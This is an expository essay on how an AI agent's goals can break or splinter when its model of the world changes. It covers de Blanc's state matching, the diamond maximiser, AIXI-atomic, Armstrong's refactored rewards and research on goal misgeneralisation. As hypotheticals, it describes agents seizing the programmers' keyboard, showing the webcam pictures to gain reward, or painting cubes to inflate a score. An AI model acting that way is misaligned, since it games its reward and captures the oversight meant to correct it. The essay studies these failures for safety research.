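An agent lives in a ring of four identical cells. It can move clockwise or anticlockwise, and its sensor gives the same reading everywhere. Its goal is to stand in the cell beside its owner's chair, which the sensor can't detect. The agent then adopts a new model that is also a ring of four cells, but with different names. Four rotations match the old ring to the new one perfectly, and each sends the goal to a different cell. All four score zero, so the random start determines which one the method picks. Averaging them wouldn't help, because every cell would then be worth a quarter and the agent would have no reason to move.

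The problem arises whenever the old model has a symmetry that the goal lacks. Let $\sigma$ be a rearrangement of the old states that leaves the old model unchanged, so that $\sigma^{-1}T_0^x\sigma=T_0^x$ for every action and $A_0\sigma=A_0$. Replace $\phi$ by $\sigma\phi$ and $\psi$ by $\psi\sigma^{-1}$. The prediction by way of the old model is then

$$(\psi\sigma^{-1})\,T_0^x\,(\sigma\phi)=\psi T_0^x\phi,$$

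exactly as before, and the other terms keep their scores too. But the translated goal has changed from $U\phi$ to $U\sigma\phi$. The two agree if the goal shares the symmetry, as "keep moving clockwise" would, but otherwise they can differ. Better predictions can't break the tie, since both models of the ring already predict every reading correctly.

Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, ran into the same difficulty with simulated robots. They wanted one robot to learn from a demonstration by another with a different body, without being told which movements correspond. Their method compares distances within each robot's own set of states and actions, and looks for a pairing $u$ that minimises

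$$\sum |d_X(x,x')-d_Y(y,y')|^2\,u_{xy}\,u_{x'y'}.$$

If two situations are far apart for one robot, their partners should be far apart for the other. The lowest possible total mismatch between these distances is the square of the *Gromov–Wasserstein distance*. A simulated "walker" learned to move by imitating a running "cheetah", a robot with a different body, but the random seed determined whether it went forwards or backwards. This could happen because both directions preserve the distances, although the task was to move in only one of them. Fickinger and colleagues suggest running the method with several seeds to find the right behaviour, which works if someone can recognise it.

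A little outside information can be enough to match the models. If the agent in the ring knows which new cell corresponds to just one old cell, such as the one it was standing in when it changed models, the moves determine how the rest match. De Blanc's models don't include the agent's current position, and the requirement to ignore names rules out using names as a clue. In a symmetrical model, names may be the only evidence left of what the goal was about, though they can mislead, as the reused country code "CS" did.

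### Finding the map

Even when one map is best, the search can miss it. De Blanc's ten runs on the corridor ended in several *local optima*, maps that no small change improves although a better one exists, even though the corridor's two maps need only 40 numbers. An engineer could compare the translated goals from several runs and stop if they differ, but matching goals wouldn't prove that the translation is right. The score also doesn't depend on the goal, so an error about an irrelevant cell counts as much as the same error about the one cell the agent cares about.

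De Blanc acknowledged that the method is not practical for large models. A model that describes a house with 20 yes-or-no features has about a million possible states, so a map between two such models has about a trillion entries. Adding one feature to each model quadruples the map's size, so even a much faster computer could handle only a few more features.

Recent proofs suggest that matching by structure alone is hard in general. *Graph Distortion Distances, Gromov–Hausdorff and the Hardness of Gromov–Wasserstein* (Breitung, Gervens and Pörzgen, 2026) gave the first formal proof that computing the Gromov–Wasserstein distance is NP-hard. A fast method for every case would therefore also solve a huge class of problems with no known fast method. *A Note on the NP-Hardness on Quadratic Optimization over Doubly Stochastic Matrices* (2026) independently proved this for the version with squared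 differences. Neither proof covers de Blanc's formula, where actions and shared sensor readings also guide the match.

The corridor example may make matching look easier than it is. Breitung and colleagues also studied one-to-one matches between networks with equal numbers of points, scored by the largest change in the distance between any two points. If one network is a simple line, like a corridor, a fast algorithm finds the best match. If both are branching trees, no fast algorithm can guarantee a match within any factor smaller than two of the best, unless P = NP. This is true even when no point has more than three neighbours.

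Shared sensor readings make a related problem much more manageable. Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently*, compare systems that change by chance, without actions. Each state has a numerical label $r$, and the distance between states $x$ and $y$ satisfies

$$d(x,y)=(1-\gamma)|r(x)-r(y)|+\gamma\min_p\sum_{x',y'}p(x',y')\,d(x',y').$$

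Here $p$ pairs up the possible next states, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later differences less weight. Two states are close if their labels agree now and their likely futures stay close. Calo and colleagues expressed computing this distance as a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, and found an efficient algorithm for it.

The corridor fits this framework if the agent always moves the same way. Let the labels for "left end", "neither" and "right end" be 0, 1 and 2, and let $\gamma=0.9$. If the agent always moves left, the old second cell is at distance 0 from the new second cell and 0.09 from the new third. If it always moves right, the old second cell is at distance 0.081 from the new second cell and 0 from the new third. The middle cell's half value therefore reflects a conflict between the two directions, so a better search wouldn't remove it.

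### New sensors

De Blanc assumes that the agent's actions and sensor readings stay the same, and leaves replaced hardware as an open problem. If a camera replaces the corridor sensor, the columns of $A_0$ and $A_1$ list different readings and the formula can't compare them. The transition terms still work, and they distinguish the ends of the corridor as long as "left" and "right" keep their meanings. If the motors change too, and nobody knows which new command means "right", the correct map and its mirror image score equally well. The agent could then go to the wrong end of the corridor.

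Fickinger and colleagues' pairing method requires no common sensors, and it transferred a swinging motion from a system described by three numbers to one described by five. But someone has to choose how to measure distance within each system, and the symmetry problem remains. A simpler precaution is to run the old and new sensors together for a while before removing the old ones. The paired readings would then show how to translate one sensor's output into the other's, just as documents embedded by two models can be used to train an adapter. Defining goals on the sensor readings would avoid the need for a map between states, but de Blanc rejected this because the readings are only a proxy for what programmers want to change in the world.

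### Later attempts

Pärnpuu found in 2016 that little formal work had followed de Blanc's paper. *A sketch of a value learning sovereign*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, applies the same formula to an AI that has learned a person's values in that person's own concepts. Its $\phi$ maps each possible history of the world in the AI's model to a distribution over histories in the person's model. The map would have to be right almost everywhere, because a capable planner searches for the history with the highest translated value. If $\phi$ matches even one terrible history with a pleasant one, the planner may choose the terrible history.

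Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a looser link between models in *Generalised models imperfect morphisms and informational*. A relation can join states of two models, and Armstrong compares the weights each model gives to the related states. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, by a mathematician who tried to build on this work, found that the framework doesn't settle which relations count as valid translations.

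*ASPECT* (2026), a paper on transferring skills between tasks, uses a stricter criterion. It calls two tasks analogous if some map $h$ from new states to old ones preserves both transition probabilities and rewards, so that $R_{\text{new}}(s,a)=R_{\text{old}}(h(s),a)$. Requiring rewards to match can rule out a false match like the backwards walker. But checking this requires a reward function for the new task, and an agent in an ontological crisis needs the map to get one.

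Wentworth and Lorell asked a different question: which old concepts are sure to have a translation? Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the world, and let $\Lambda$ be a hidden variable in the old model. $\Lambda$ is sure to have a translation if $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$ once $\Lambda$ is known, and if $\Lambda$ can be worked out from either part alone. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. It can be worked out from any small region of the gas, and once it is known, one region gives almost no further information about a distant one.

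If the new model makes the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and its hidden variables fully explain the connection between them, then $\Lambda$ is a function of those variables. This is because any information found in both $X_1$ and $X_2$ must also be in whatever explains their connection. The function computes the old variable from the new ones, which is the direction needed to translate a goal. Wentworth and Lorell also proved that no other kind of hidden variable has this guarantee, and that the result still holds when the conditions are met only approximately.

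Their theorem helps with an example in de Blanc's introduction, where an agent that must keep a region at a set temperature replaces classical physics with quantum physics. The new model may contain no atoms of the old kind, but if it meets the conditions, its variables still determine the temperature, though the theorem doesn't provide a way to calculate it. The theorem doesn't cover the second cell of the corridor, because the agent can't tell from a reading of "neither" which cell it is in, and the two models give different times for when it will reach the wall.

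## What goes wrong when a goal is tied to one picture of the world?

De Blanc's agent replaces its model and then has to translate its goal. An agent can also go wrong by keeping its model, because a goal can stay well defined in the old concepts after it stops referring to anything real. The standard example is the *diamond maximiser*, an agent that tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, the AI safety website Eliezer Yudkowsky started, gives this agent unlimited computing power and has it measure diamond by counting the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Diamond makes a good test case because the goal looks exact, so any trouble can't come from the vagueness of human values.

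### Unknown carbon

The programmer may not know what carbon ultimately consists of. A carbon atom has six protons, and protons consist of quarks, but quarks may consist of something else. Arbital calls this the unknown substrate.

The programmer may also not know where carbon appears in the agent's model, a problem known as unknown representation. LessWrong's tutorial on the subject describes a programmer who shows the agent graphite and diamond through a webcam and notes which parts of the model respond. The agent then reorganises its model to run faster, and the programmer has to start again, although nobody has discovered any new physics. The agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it finds a new theory of matter.

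### Looking for diamonds inside AIXI

*AIXI* is Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. At each step it receives an observation and a reward, both as numbers, and outputs an action. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could turn its actions into observations and rewards. A program $q$ that is $\ell(q)$ bits long starts with weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI discards programs whose predictions fail, then takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over the surviving programs by weight.

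To make AIXI pursue diamonds instead of rewards, a programmer would have to read the amount of diamond out of each program that predicts AIXI's inputs. But the programmer knows only what the inputs and outputs mean, and anything could happen inside the program. In one of Arbital's examples, a program predicts the webcam by simulating a universe where a superintelligent civilisation evolves and does the predicting. The utility function would have to decode that universe, find the civilisation and read its thoughts. Even then, this would work only if the civilisation had worked out how much diamond exists in AIXI's own world. Rewarding AIXI for pictures of diamonds doesn't work either, because it could put pictures in front of the webcam.

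### A universe of classical atoms

Arbital therefore considers a restricted variant, AIXI-atomic, whose programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Every hypothesis is a simulated universe of classical atoms, in a common format that lists each atom's type and the atoms it is bonded to. Carbon is type 6, and the utility function counts the type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms, so it gives a definite number for every hypothesis. For simplicity, the example assumes that the classical rules reproduce everything the programmers have observed so far and that the agent knows how to convert simulated light into webcam data.

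The agent then goes to work in the real universe:

1. It observes the results of nuclear and quantum experiments, which no ordinary arrangement of classical atoms would produce.
2. It can't adopt nuclear physics, because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. But classical atoms can form a computer, and a computer can simulate quantum physics. The agent concludes that a giant computer made of atoms is feeding its webcam.
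3. It counts diamonds as before. Simulated carbon is only a pattern in the giant computer's memory, so none of it counts as type 6.
4. It chooses the actions that it expects to produce the most diamond in the universe outside the giant computer.

The giant computer is the shortest explanation the agent can express, even though it looks silly. Suppose patching an ordinary atomic universe takes 20 extra bits for every anomalous result, while describing the giant computer takes 10,000 bits once. After 500 anomalous results, the two explanations are equally long. Each further one divides the patched universe's weight relative to the giant computer by $2^{20}$, or about a million.

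It isn't clear what such an agent would do. Diamonds in our world would matter to it only if making them happened to affect the imagined universe outside.

### Believing and caring

It might seem that the agent only needs better physics. Suppose its programmers give it every possible hypothesis but leave the utility function alone, so that it returns zero wherever it finds no type-6 atoms. Let $F$ be the set of hypotheses with fundamental carbon and $N$ all the others. The expected utility of a plan $a$ is

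$$\sum_{h\in F}P(h)\,U(h,a)+\sum_{h\in N}P(h)\cdot 0.$$

The second sum is zero for every plan. Dividing the first by $P(F)$ doesn't change the ranking of plans, and gives

$$\sum_{h\in F}P(h\mid F)\,U(h,a),$$

which is the expected utility for an agent that never considered $N$ at all. New evidence can't separate the two agents, because Bayes' rule shifts the relative weights within $F$ identically for both. An agent that cares only about fundamental carbon therefore acts exactly like one that believes only in fundamental carbon. This is true even if $P(F)$ is one in a trillion. If it is exactly zero, every plan scores the same and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

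Testing the agent's science wouldn't expose the fault. Both agents would predict nuclear experiments correctly, since the giant computer simulates the right physics.

Pärnpuu reproduces a 2011 typology in which Stuart Armstrong rated the danger of an AI with a broken goal. He rated it as nil if the AI can no longer understand the world, low if the goal is completely scrambled and the AI can't influence it, and highest if the new goal is the old one with a lot of noise added, because people would struggle to notice the change. The second rating seems too low. An agent that sees a one-in-a-trillion chance of affecting what it values still has a reason to gather resources and act on that chance, as AIXI-atomic does.

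### Does AIXI-atomic have a crisis at all?

AIXI-atomic never has an ontological crisis by de Blanc's definition, because its beliefs and its goal share one fixed ontology. If its hypotheses are rich enough, it models new phenomena using the old parts. Otherwise, its predictions get worse. Either way, its utility function still applies to every state it can imagine. The problem is for its designers, who meant the diamonds in our world. Dai's robot at least crashed when its goal lost its meaning, but this agent would confidently keep pursuing its goal.

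Designers may also never build such an agent. A commenter on Arbital's article says the problem comes from the diamond example, which leads people to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it. The commenter argues that a realistic agent would instead learn what a word such as "programmer" refers to, and could repeat that learning process after its model of physics changed. The commenter adds that the philosopher Nick Bostrom seemed to have had the same response independently.

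If so, designers should worry first about whether the agent correctly extends what it has learned to new cases. This matters in everyday use, well before any revolution in physics, and an agent that has always done it well will probably handle such a revolution too.

The objection is persuasive against writing goals by hand, which LessWrong's tutorial also advises against. But an agent can relearn a term only if it still has the examples it first learned from, and if those examples determine how the term applies to new cases. An agent that kept its labelled photographs of diamonds could probably identify diamond again in a nuclear model, but the photographs wouldn't show whether the number of neutrons affects what counts as diamond.

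### Carbon with extra neutrons

If the agent should still value diamond, the designers want it to rebind "carbon" to atoms with six protons and keep counting. According to Arbital, nobody has a candidate formula for rebinding. De Blanc's method of matching states is arguably a candidate, but it works only for models with few enough states to list.

One of Arbital's suggestions is to search each new model for something that fits a description. Carbon, for example, could be described as an object made of six each of three kinds of smaller thing, and bonded to four objects like itself in a tetrahedron. The models would need a readable format, such as diagrams of cause and effect, instead of arbitrary programs. Even then, the best diagram might simulate some other program, which would hide the diamonds again.

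The description also makes a choice that nobody may have intended. Six protons, six neutrons and six electrons make carbon-12. About 1.1% of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has a seventh neutron. If only carbon-12 counts, an atom in a natural diamond counts only when it and its four neighbours are all carbon-12, which has a probability of

$$0.989^5\approx 0.946.$$

If the agent counted only atoms with six protons and six neutrons as carbon, every ordinary diamond would lose about 5% of its value, and the agent would have a reason to take diamonds apart and replace the heavier atoms. A description based only on protons avoids this but also includes carbon-14, which is radioactive. Half of a carbon-14 diamond would turn into nitrogen within about 5,700 years. The programmers who wrote "carbon" knew nothing about neutrons, so their definition doesn't favour either description.

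The parallel with chimpanzees shows why more science may not help. Two people could agree that chimpanzees can plan and empathise but lack recursive language, and still disagree about how much chimpanzees matter. A new definition of "person" settles that question, even if whoever wrote it knew nothing about chimpanzees.

An agent could still bind its goal to carbon-12, which any reasonable reading of the goal includes, and treat the other isotopes as open questions. LessWrong's tutorial also suggests tying the goal to a higher level of the agent's model. A practical agent would think about wings when it designs aircraft and about atoms when it does chemistry. If its goal referred to "that hard, sparkly stuff", the agent could change its account of what the stuff is made of when its physics changed. But the tutorial notes that nobody had worked out how to do probability theory with such layered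 models.

### Who counts as a programmer?

An agent that is unsure about carbon-14 could ask its programmers, but only if it can identify them in its world-model. If its goal describes programmers as things made of fundamental carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it can't identify them. LessWrong's tutorial points out that the ontology problem could therefore disable the mechanism meant to correct it.

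The programmers could define themselves as whoever types at a certain keyboard. The agent could then get the answers it wanted by taking control of the keyboard, just as AIXI could show itself pictures of diamonds. Arbital mentions defining the programmers as the agents that caused the AI's code, but "cause" is ambiguous. In the tutorial's example, the cause of a picture of a diamond could be the light, the diamond, the pressure that formed it underground or the laws of physics. Similarly, the cause of the code could be the programmers, the company that hired them or the evolution of their species.

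An agent that learned to recognise its programmers from examples could learn to do so again after its world-model changes. It would be safer still to keep the old model running until the agent has identified the right people using the new one.

### One problem or several?

Pärnpuu argued in 2016 that researchers had treated five different problems as one. Three involve a change in the level of detail, and the table lists these first, from easiest to hardest. The other two involve a change of context.

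| Problem | Example | What might solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reduction | Heat turns out to be the motion of molecules | A "bridge law" that equates the old term with a new one |
| Multiple realisability | Many different brain states all count as pain | More observation, and sometimes a theory of what the states share |
| Incommensurability | Newton's "mass" has no single equivalent in relativity | An understanding of both theories |
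| Environmental context | A language program that knew only letters learns about punctuation | A comparison of how well the agent does with each model |
| Social context | A society that once excluded slaves from "person" now includes everyone | Evidence from how people speak and behave |

Carbon belongs in more than one row. "Six protons" is a bridge law, but several kinds of nucleus realise the same element.

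A wider context can help or mislead an agent. A language program should account for punctuation, because it changes what sentences mean. But an agent that drives people to work to help the economy might stop driving after it learns astronomy, because the value of one trip is practically zero when measured against the whole universe. Pärnpuu suggests that an agent simulate both models and keep the one that achieves its goal better. This works only if the measure of success means the same thing in both models, and Pärnpuu concedes that a broken measure might still return plausible numbers. An agent that chose its concepts this way could also favour those that made its task look easy.

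Social concepts carry a different risk. An agent that learned "person" from how people speak and behave in a slave society would have learned that slaves don't count as people.

Pärnpuu's division helps an engineer who already knows what kind of change has happened. The agent would have to work that out itself, and Pärnpuu offers no reliable way to do so. Pärnpuu was still inclined to expect a unified solution eventually, and took the human brain as evidence that one system can handle many of these cases.

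### Could a program do it automatically?

There is some reason for optimism. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which they could do only if they already divided the world much as adults do. Engineers can also graft parts of one neural network onto another, which suggests that separately trained networks develop similar concepts.

Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee of translation covers only concepts that an agent can work out from either of two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A rival model could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as its hidden variable, since either one is enough to explain the connection between them. A concept that translates into every such model must therefore be a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone. In 2025 they thought they had proved that a looser, probabilistic version of the conditions always implies the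 strict one, but the proof had a fatal flaw.

Suppose a model predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. An algorithm for *automated ontology identification* would build a "reporter" that reads the model's internal calculations and answers the question "Is the diamond in the vault?", using labels that people provide only for easy cases. An argument against full automation starts from two modest requirements for the reporter. It must never answer yes when the truth is no, though it may wrongly answer no. It must also correctly answer yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

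If the algorithm always succeeds, its new answers are as reliable as the human labels, so it can add them to the training data and run again. The set of cases with a safe yes then keeps growing,

$$B_0\subset B_1\subset B_2\subset\cdots,$$

and can stop only when the reporter answers every case correctly.

That would be surprising, because some cases depend on what people value. If someone turned a diamond into its exact mirror image, its owner wouldn't mind. If someone did the same to every molecule of a dog, the dog would look healthy at first but then starve, because it couldn't digest ordinary food. The labels were answers to factual questions about easy cases, so they contain no information about why reflection matters for dogs but not for diamonds. The algorithm would have had no source for this knowledge, which suggests that no such algorithm exists.

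The argument isn't a proof, because each round could add less than the one before, and the process might then never reach the strange cases. The original question was also meant to cover only cases with a clear answer, so the reporter can safely answer no to the rest. A planner that accepts only plans that get a yes would then choose one in which the diamond clearly stays where it is. Defenders of the argument reply that recognising where the clear cases end also requires knowledge of human values, since rotating a dog is harmless and reflecting it is fatal. Even if they are right, they have ruled out only an algorithm with a perfect safety record. A practical method could tolerate some errors, although a wrong yes in the training data would distort every later round. Requiring several reporters to agree would give only limited protection, because reporters trained on the same labels would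 probably share mistakes.

Demski (2025), in *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, asks what an agent should learn from a model that is useful but wrong, such as the school picture of electrons circling an atom like planets. If a more capable agent trains on unlimited labels from the old model, it will eventually copy the old model's mistakes. Demski suggests that each label should only shift the odds, and that the total shift should have a limit. For example, the first label might double the odds of a claim, the second multiply them by $2^{1/2}$ and the third by $2^{1/4}$. However many labels follow, the odds can't rise by more than a factor of

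$$2^{1+\frac12+\frac14+\cdots}=4.$$

An agent that began undecided would end up at most 80% confident, so better evidence could still outweigh the old model. Demski doesn't expect the method to help the agent generalise to cases unlike the earlier ones, such as a carbon-14 diamond for an agent that learned about diamonds before it knew about neutrons.

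## What should an agent do when categories split or new possibilities appear?

An agent that values diamond and then learns about neutrons has to decide what a carbon-14 diamond is worth and how likely it is to meet one. Stuart Armstrong proposed a formal treatment of the value question in 2020. Economists and philosophers have worked on the probability question, which they call *awareness growth*.

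### Carrying a reward into a finer model

Armstrong describes a model as a triple, $M=(F,E,Q)$. $F$ is the set of features the model uses, and $E$ is the set of environments it covers. $Q$ gives the probability of some facts about an environment given others. In the ideal gas model, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and the amount of gas. The environments are rooms and tubes under ordinary conditions, and $Q$ is the ideal gas law, which gives any one of the four quantities from the other three.

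A new model $M^*=(F^*,E^*,Q^*)$ is a *refinement* of $M$ if it covers every old environment and predicts at least as well there. Armstrong defines "covers" precisely using a map $q$ which, like de Blanc's $\phi$, runs from new to old. It maps some of the new environments onto the old ones, so that each old environment has at least one counterpart. For example, van der Waals's model of gases adds the volume that the molecules take up, which differs from gas to gas. The old model had a single environment called "a litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure". The new one has separate environments for a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on, and $q$ maps them all to the old environment by ignoring the extra feature.

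Suppose the agent has a reward $R$ that gives each old environment a score. A *refactoring* of $R$ is a reward $R^*$ on the new environments that agrees with the old one wherever $q$ applies:

$$R^*(e^*)=R(q(e^*)).$$

If the agent's reward was the number of litres of gas, a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen now score the same. This definition handles a pure split easily, because each new category inherits the value of the old one. New environments that $q$ doesn't cover are harder, because the formula leaves $R^*$ undetermined there. Whether a carbon-14 diamond is a hard case therefore depends on $q$. It keeps its full value if the designers treat it as one of the old diamonds seen in more detail, but its value is open if they think the old model covered only natural diamonds. The formalism doesn't decide between these readings, so someone can settle a question of value just by choosing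 $q$.

### The furry red cube

Armstrong borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky about a factory with two kinds of object. One kind is a smooth red cube that stays dark at night, and the other is a furry blue egg that glows. Suppose the agent's reward counts red things. A refined model also records texture, shape and glow, so the old reward can be refactored in many ways. The table shows four of them, and the reward each would assign to two objects that never appeared in training.

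| New reward | Ordinary red cube | Ordinary blue egg | Furry red cube | Smooth blue cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 for smooth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ½ for red, ½ for smooth | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| 1 for cube, ½ for smooth, ½ for dark, −1 for red | 1 | 0 | ½ | 2 |

All four rewards agree on every object in training, so no test on those objects can distinguish them. They disagree once the agent encounters a furry red cube. This is *splintering*, in which the old reward can reasonably be extended in several conflicting ways.

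The reward in the last row treats redness as a defect, yet it makes no mistakes in training. It would work even if the agent could see only colours, because the agent would infer from a red patch that the object is probably a smooth, dark cube. But an agent with this reward could double its score by painting the cubes blue.

The four rewards disagree only when features that used to occur together start to occur separately. Extra detail doesn't always cause this. If a better camera divides "red" into red and reddish purple, and every cube is one or the other, the rewards still agree.

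### What makes a continuation natural

If every refactoring counted, almost any change would splinter almost any reward. For example, the rule "Count red things, except the one that arrived this morning" also fits every training object. Armstrong therefore considers only *natural* refactorings, which roughly match the old reward and are simple to define in terms of the new features. A refinement splinters a reward if two natural refactorings clearly disagree.

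Armstrong acknowledged that "simple" and "roughly" are vague here. Simplicity might mean the length of the shortest program that computes the reward, but that length depends on the features the program starts with. A short rule about temperature gets longer if the model stores each temperature as a difference from some standard. A test meant to guide an agent through a change of ontology can therefore give results that depend on which ontology the agent uses.

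The simplest way to extend a goal to a new situation can be wrong. One reader of Armstrong's proposal imagined a factory manager who keeps one red cube and one blue egg in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot should leave those two alone, but the definition excludes arbitrary exceptions of this kind.

### Why translations should not be chained

An agent that updates its concepts many times goes wrong if it translates its reward from each model to the next, even if every translation is correct. Armstrong's definition shows why. Suppose that in training every red thing is a cube and every blue thing is an egg.

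1. The agent's original model records only colour and covers only the training objects. Its reward counts red things.
2. The agent moves into a wider world that contains red eggs and blue cubes, but it still records only colour. The one natural continuation is to count red things.
3. The agent starts to record shape as well. Starting from its model in step 2, the natural continuation is still to count red things.

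Translating directly from the training situation to the final model makes "count red things" and "count cubes" equally natural interpretations, because the trainers rewarded things that were both red and cubes. The chained translation hides this ambiguity. The model in step 2 could express only one of the interpretations, so the agent adopted it by default and ended up certain of it, though the trainers never specified it.

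Converting Yang and Feng's land-cover vectors in stages also caused problems, but those came from errors that added up across the stages. In this case no stage contains an error, so checking each stage wouldn't find the fault. The agent has to go back to the training situation every time its model changes.

To work out which goals fit its training after discovering a new feature, an agent needs records that show whether the training objects had that feature. Suppose the agent later learns that some objects contain palladium. If every training cube contained it, "count things with palladium" is another possible goal, but photographs of the cubes wouldn't show whether they did.

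When the agent goes back to the start, it should discard its own earlier extrapolations but keep what people said later. If someone rewarded it for a red egg during step 2, that reward is new evidence in favour of colour and belongs with the training data.

### Asking, and acting cautiously

Armstrong first suggests that the agent ask a person when its reward splinters. Human feedback is slow and expensive, but the agent can use splintering to decide which questions are worth asking. The factory robot can sort a million ordinary cubes without help and ask only about the furry one.

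When nobody is available to answer, the agent can act cautiously. One method, *inverse reward design*, treats the reward the designers wrote as evidence about the reward they meant. The agent then chooses the option whose lowest score, across the rewards that fit the evidence, is highest. Suppose the robot can collect either 10 ordinary red cubes or 25 furry ones. The ordinary cubes score 10 whether the designers meant "red" or "smooth". The furry cubes score 25 if they meant "red" and 0 if they meant "smooth". An agent that weighted the two readings equally and maximized its average score would collect the furry cubes, which average 12.5, while a cautious agent would collect the ordinary ones.

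Armstrong argued that cautious methods usually lack a good measure of when to be cautious, and that splintering provides one. But the worst case gets worse with every extra reading the agent considers. If each option scores zero on some reading, the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. How cautious the agent is therefore depends on which refactorings count as natural, and that definition is the scheme's weak point.

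Another cautious method is to penalise situations unlike those in training. An AI that learned to tell happy people from sad ones might replace everyone with smiling robots, because all its examples were human and it never had to learn that this mattered. Armstrong suggests adding a term to the reward,

$$R(e)+\alpha\log Q(e),$$

where $Q(e)$ is the probability of environment $e$ in the training model and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a world of smiling robots had a probability of one in a million, the added term would be about $-13.8\alpha$. Unfortunately, any date after the end of training has a probability of zero, so the penalty for tomorrow is infinite. The designers have to list the features that may change, and a mistake in that list brings the original problem back.

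Asking can fail too, because people may have no answer to give. Armstrong imagines an ancient Greek AI that Homer programmed to increase people's honour. The word has since split into reputation, personal integrity, chastity, the right to precedence and several other things. If Homer had one of these in mind, a few questions would reveal it, but if he thought of honour as a single thing, his answers would only be a new decision about how to use the word. Armstrong expects happiness, which now goes along with health, friends and a continuous sense of identity, to split in the same way. Some answers are still clearly bad, such as counting a statue of a happy person as happy.

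### New inputs or new features?

Armstrong applies the same analysis to an agent that meets unfamiliar objects and to an agent that acquires new features. One commenter objected that these are different problems. For example, a program trained only on black cats and white dogs might learn to tell them apart by colour. It would fail on the first white cat, but its features (the pixels of the picture) would not have changed. The commenter preferred to keep "splintering" for changes that a learning system makes to itself. The distinction matters for prevention because engineers could watch for unfamiliar inputs in the first case and restrict how the system changes its features in the second.

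In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong put all such cases on a continuum, with changes of ontology at one end. The furry red cube example supports this view, because the agent faces the same choice whether the cube is new or the agent has only just begun to notice fur. The commenter also accepted that the remedies might be much the same once the agent is in trouble.

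But the two cases differ in what the agent can recover from its records. The cat pictures contain the animals' shapes, so a programmer can search them for another rule that fits. When an agent acquires a new feature, its old records may not include that feature, as with the palladium.

### Ambiguous goals in trained systems

Machine learning researchers call the factory's problem *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls training ambiguous if two goals lead to the same behaviour during training but different behaviour elsewhere. It proves that many training methods can produce an agent with the wrong goal when training is ambiguous.

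An obvious remedy is to train on cases where the goals diverge. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains that ordinary training neglects these cases because they are rare and it maximises the average score. Suppose one training situation in 10,000 separates the goals, and an agent with the wrong goal scores nothing there. The agent loses only 0.01% of its average score, so training does little to correct its goal. *Minimax regret* training instead concentrates on the situation where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, which here is the rare situation, with a shortfall of 100%. The paper presents this approach as promising, but it requires a correct score for the unusual situation, which designers can't supply if they can't decide about furry cubes.

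Other researchers look for ambiguity by training several reward models and seeing where they disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same human comparisons. They disagreed about the same pairs of answers, and the paper concludes that this reflects real variation in the preferences they had learned. But all ten scored the output of one shared language model, so they couldn't disagree about a distinction that the language model didn't make. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) makes an agent more cautious by lowering an action's score when reward models, or three simulated human raters, disagree about it.

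*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a single reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each answer. Among answers rated by several people, the distribution more often had separate peaks when the raters disagreed strongly. A signal like this could help with the problem of honour, because separate peaks suggest that asking more questions will bring more disagreement instead of an answer.

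Agreement is weaker evidence that a task is clear than disagreement is that it is ambiguous. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave language models programming tasks with necessary details missing and took ten programs from each model for each task. On average, the programs differed 2.79 times as much as those for the complete tasks. Yet on one standard set of tasks, all ten programs did the same thing in 50.3% to 73.0% of cases, depending on the model and the version of the tasks. In those cases the model had used the same reading all ten times, and anyone who relied on disagreement would have thought the task was clear. The study tested ambiguous instructions rather than ambiguous rewards, but reward models trained on the same data could easily share a reading in the same way.

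Researchers can train models to decline to answer when they notice ambiguity. *HumblePRM* (2026) tested this with questions about images. On 931 questions with ambiguous images, the original model declined to answer, citing the ambiguity, 48.66% of the time. Training that rewarded only the final answer left this at 48.34%. Training that rewarded each step of the reasoning raised it to 61.55%, though the model still failed to respond correctly to nearly four in ten of these questions. On 1,200 questions with clear images, the two kinds of training worked about equally well. The proposed explanation is that a reward for the final answer is the same whether the model missed the ambiguity or noticed it and answered anyway.

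Correcting a model after it asks may not fix its behavior in every situation either. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), researchers built models that behave like a mixture of several policies, each for its own conditions. Further training could change which policy a model expressed without changing the policies themselves. Such a model might learn the right answer about furry cubes in one building and go back to its old rule in another. The models are deliberately artificial, so they show only that this can happen.

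### Making room for snow

An agent has a similar problem with its beliefs. In ordinary Bayesian learning, new evidence only removes possibilities or changes their weights. An agent that has considered only rain and sun can't arrive at snow this way, because snow isn't one of the possibilities it started with.

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that when a new possibility appears, the old ones should keep their probability ratios. If $P$ gives the probabilities before the discovery and $P^+$ those after it, then for any two of the old possibilities $A$ and $B$

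$$\frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

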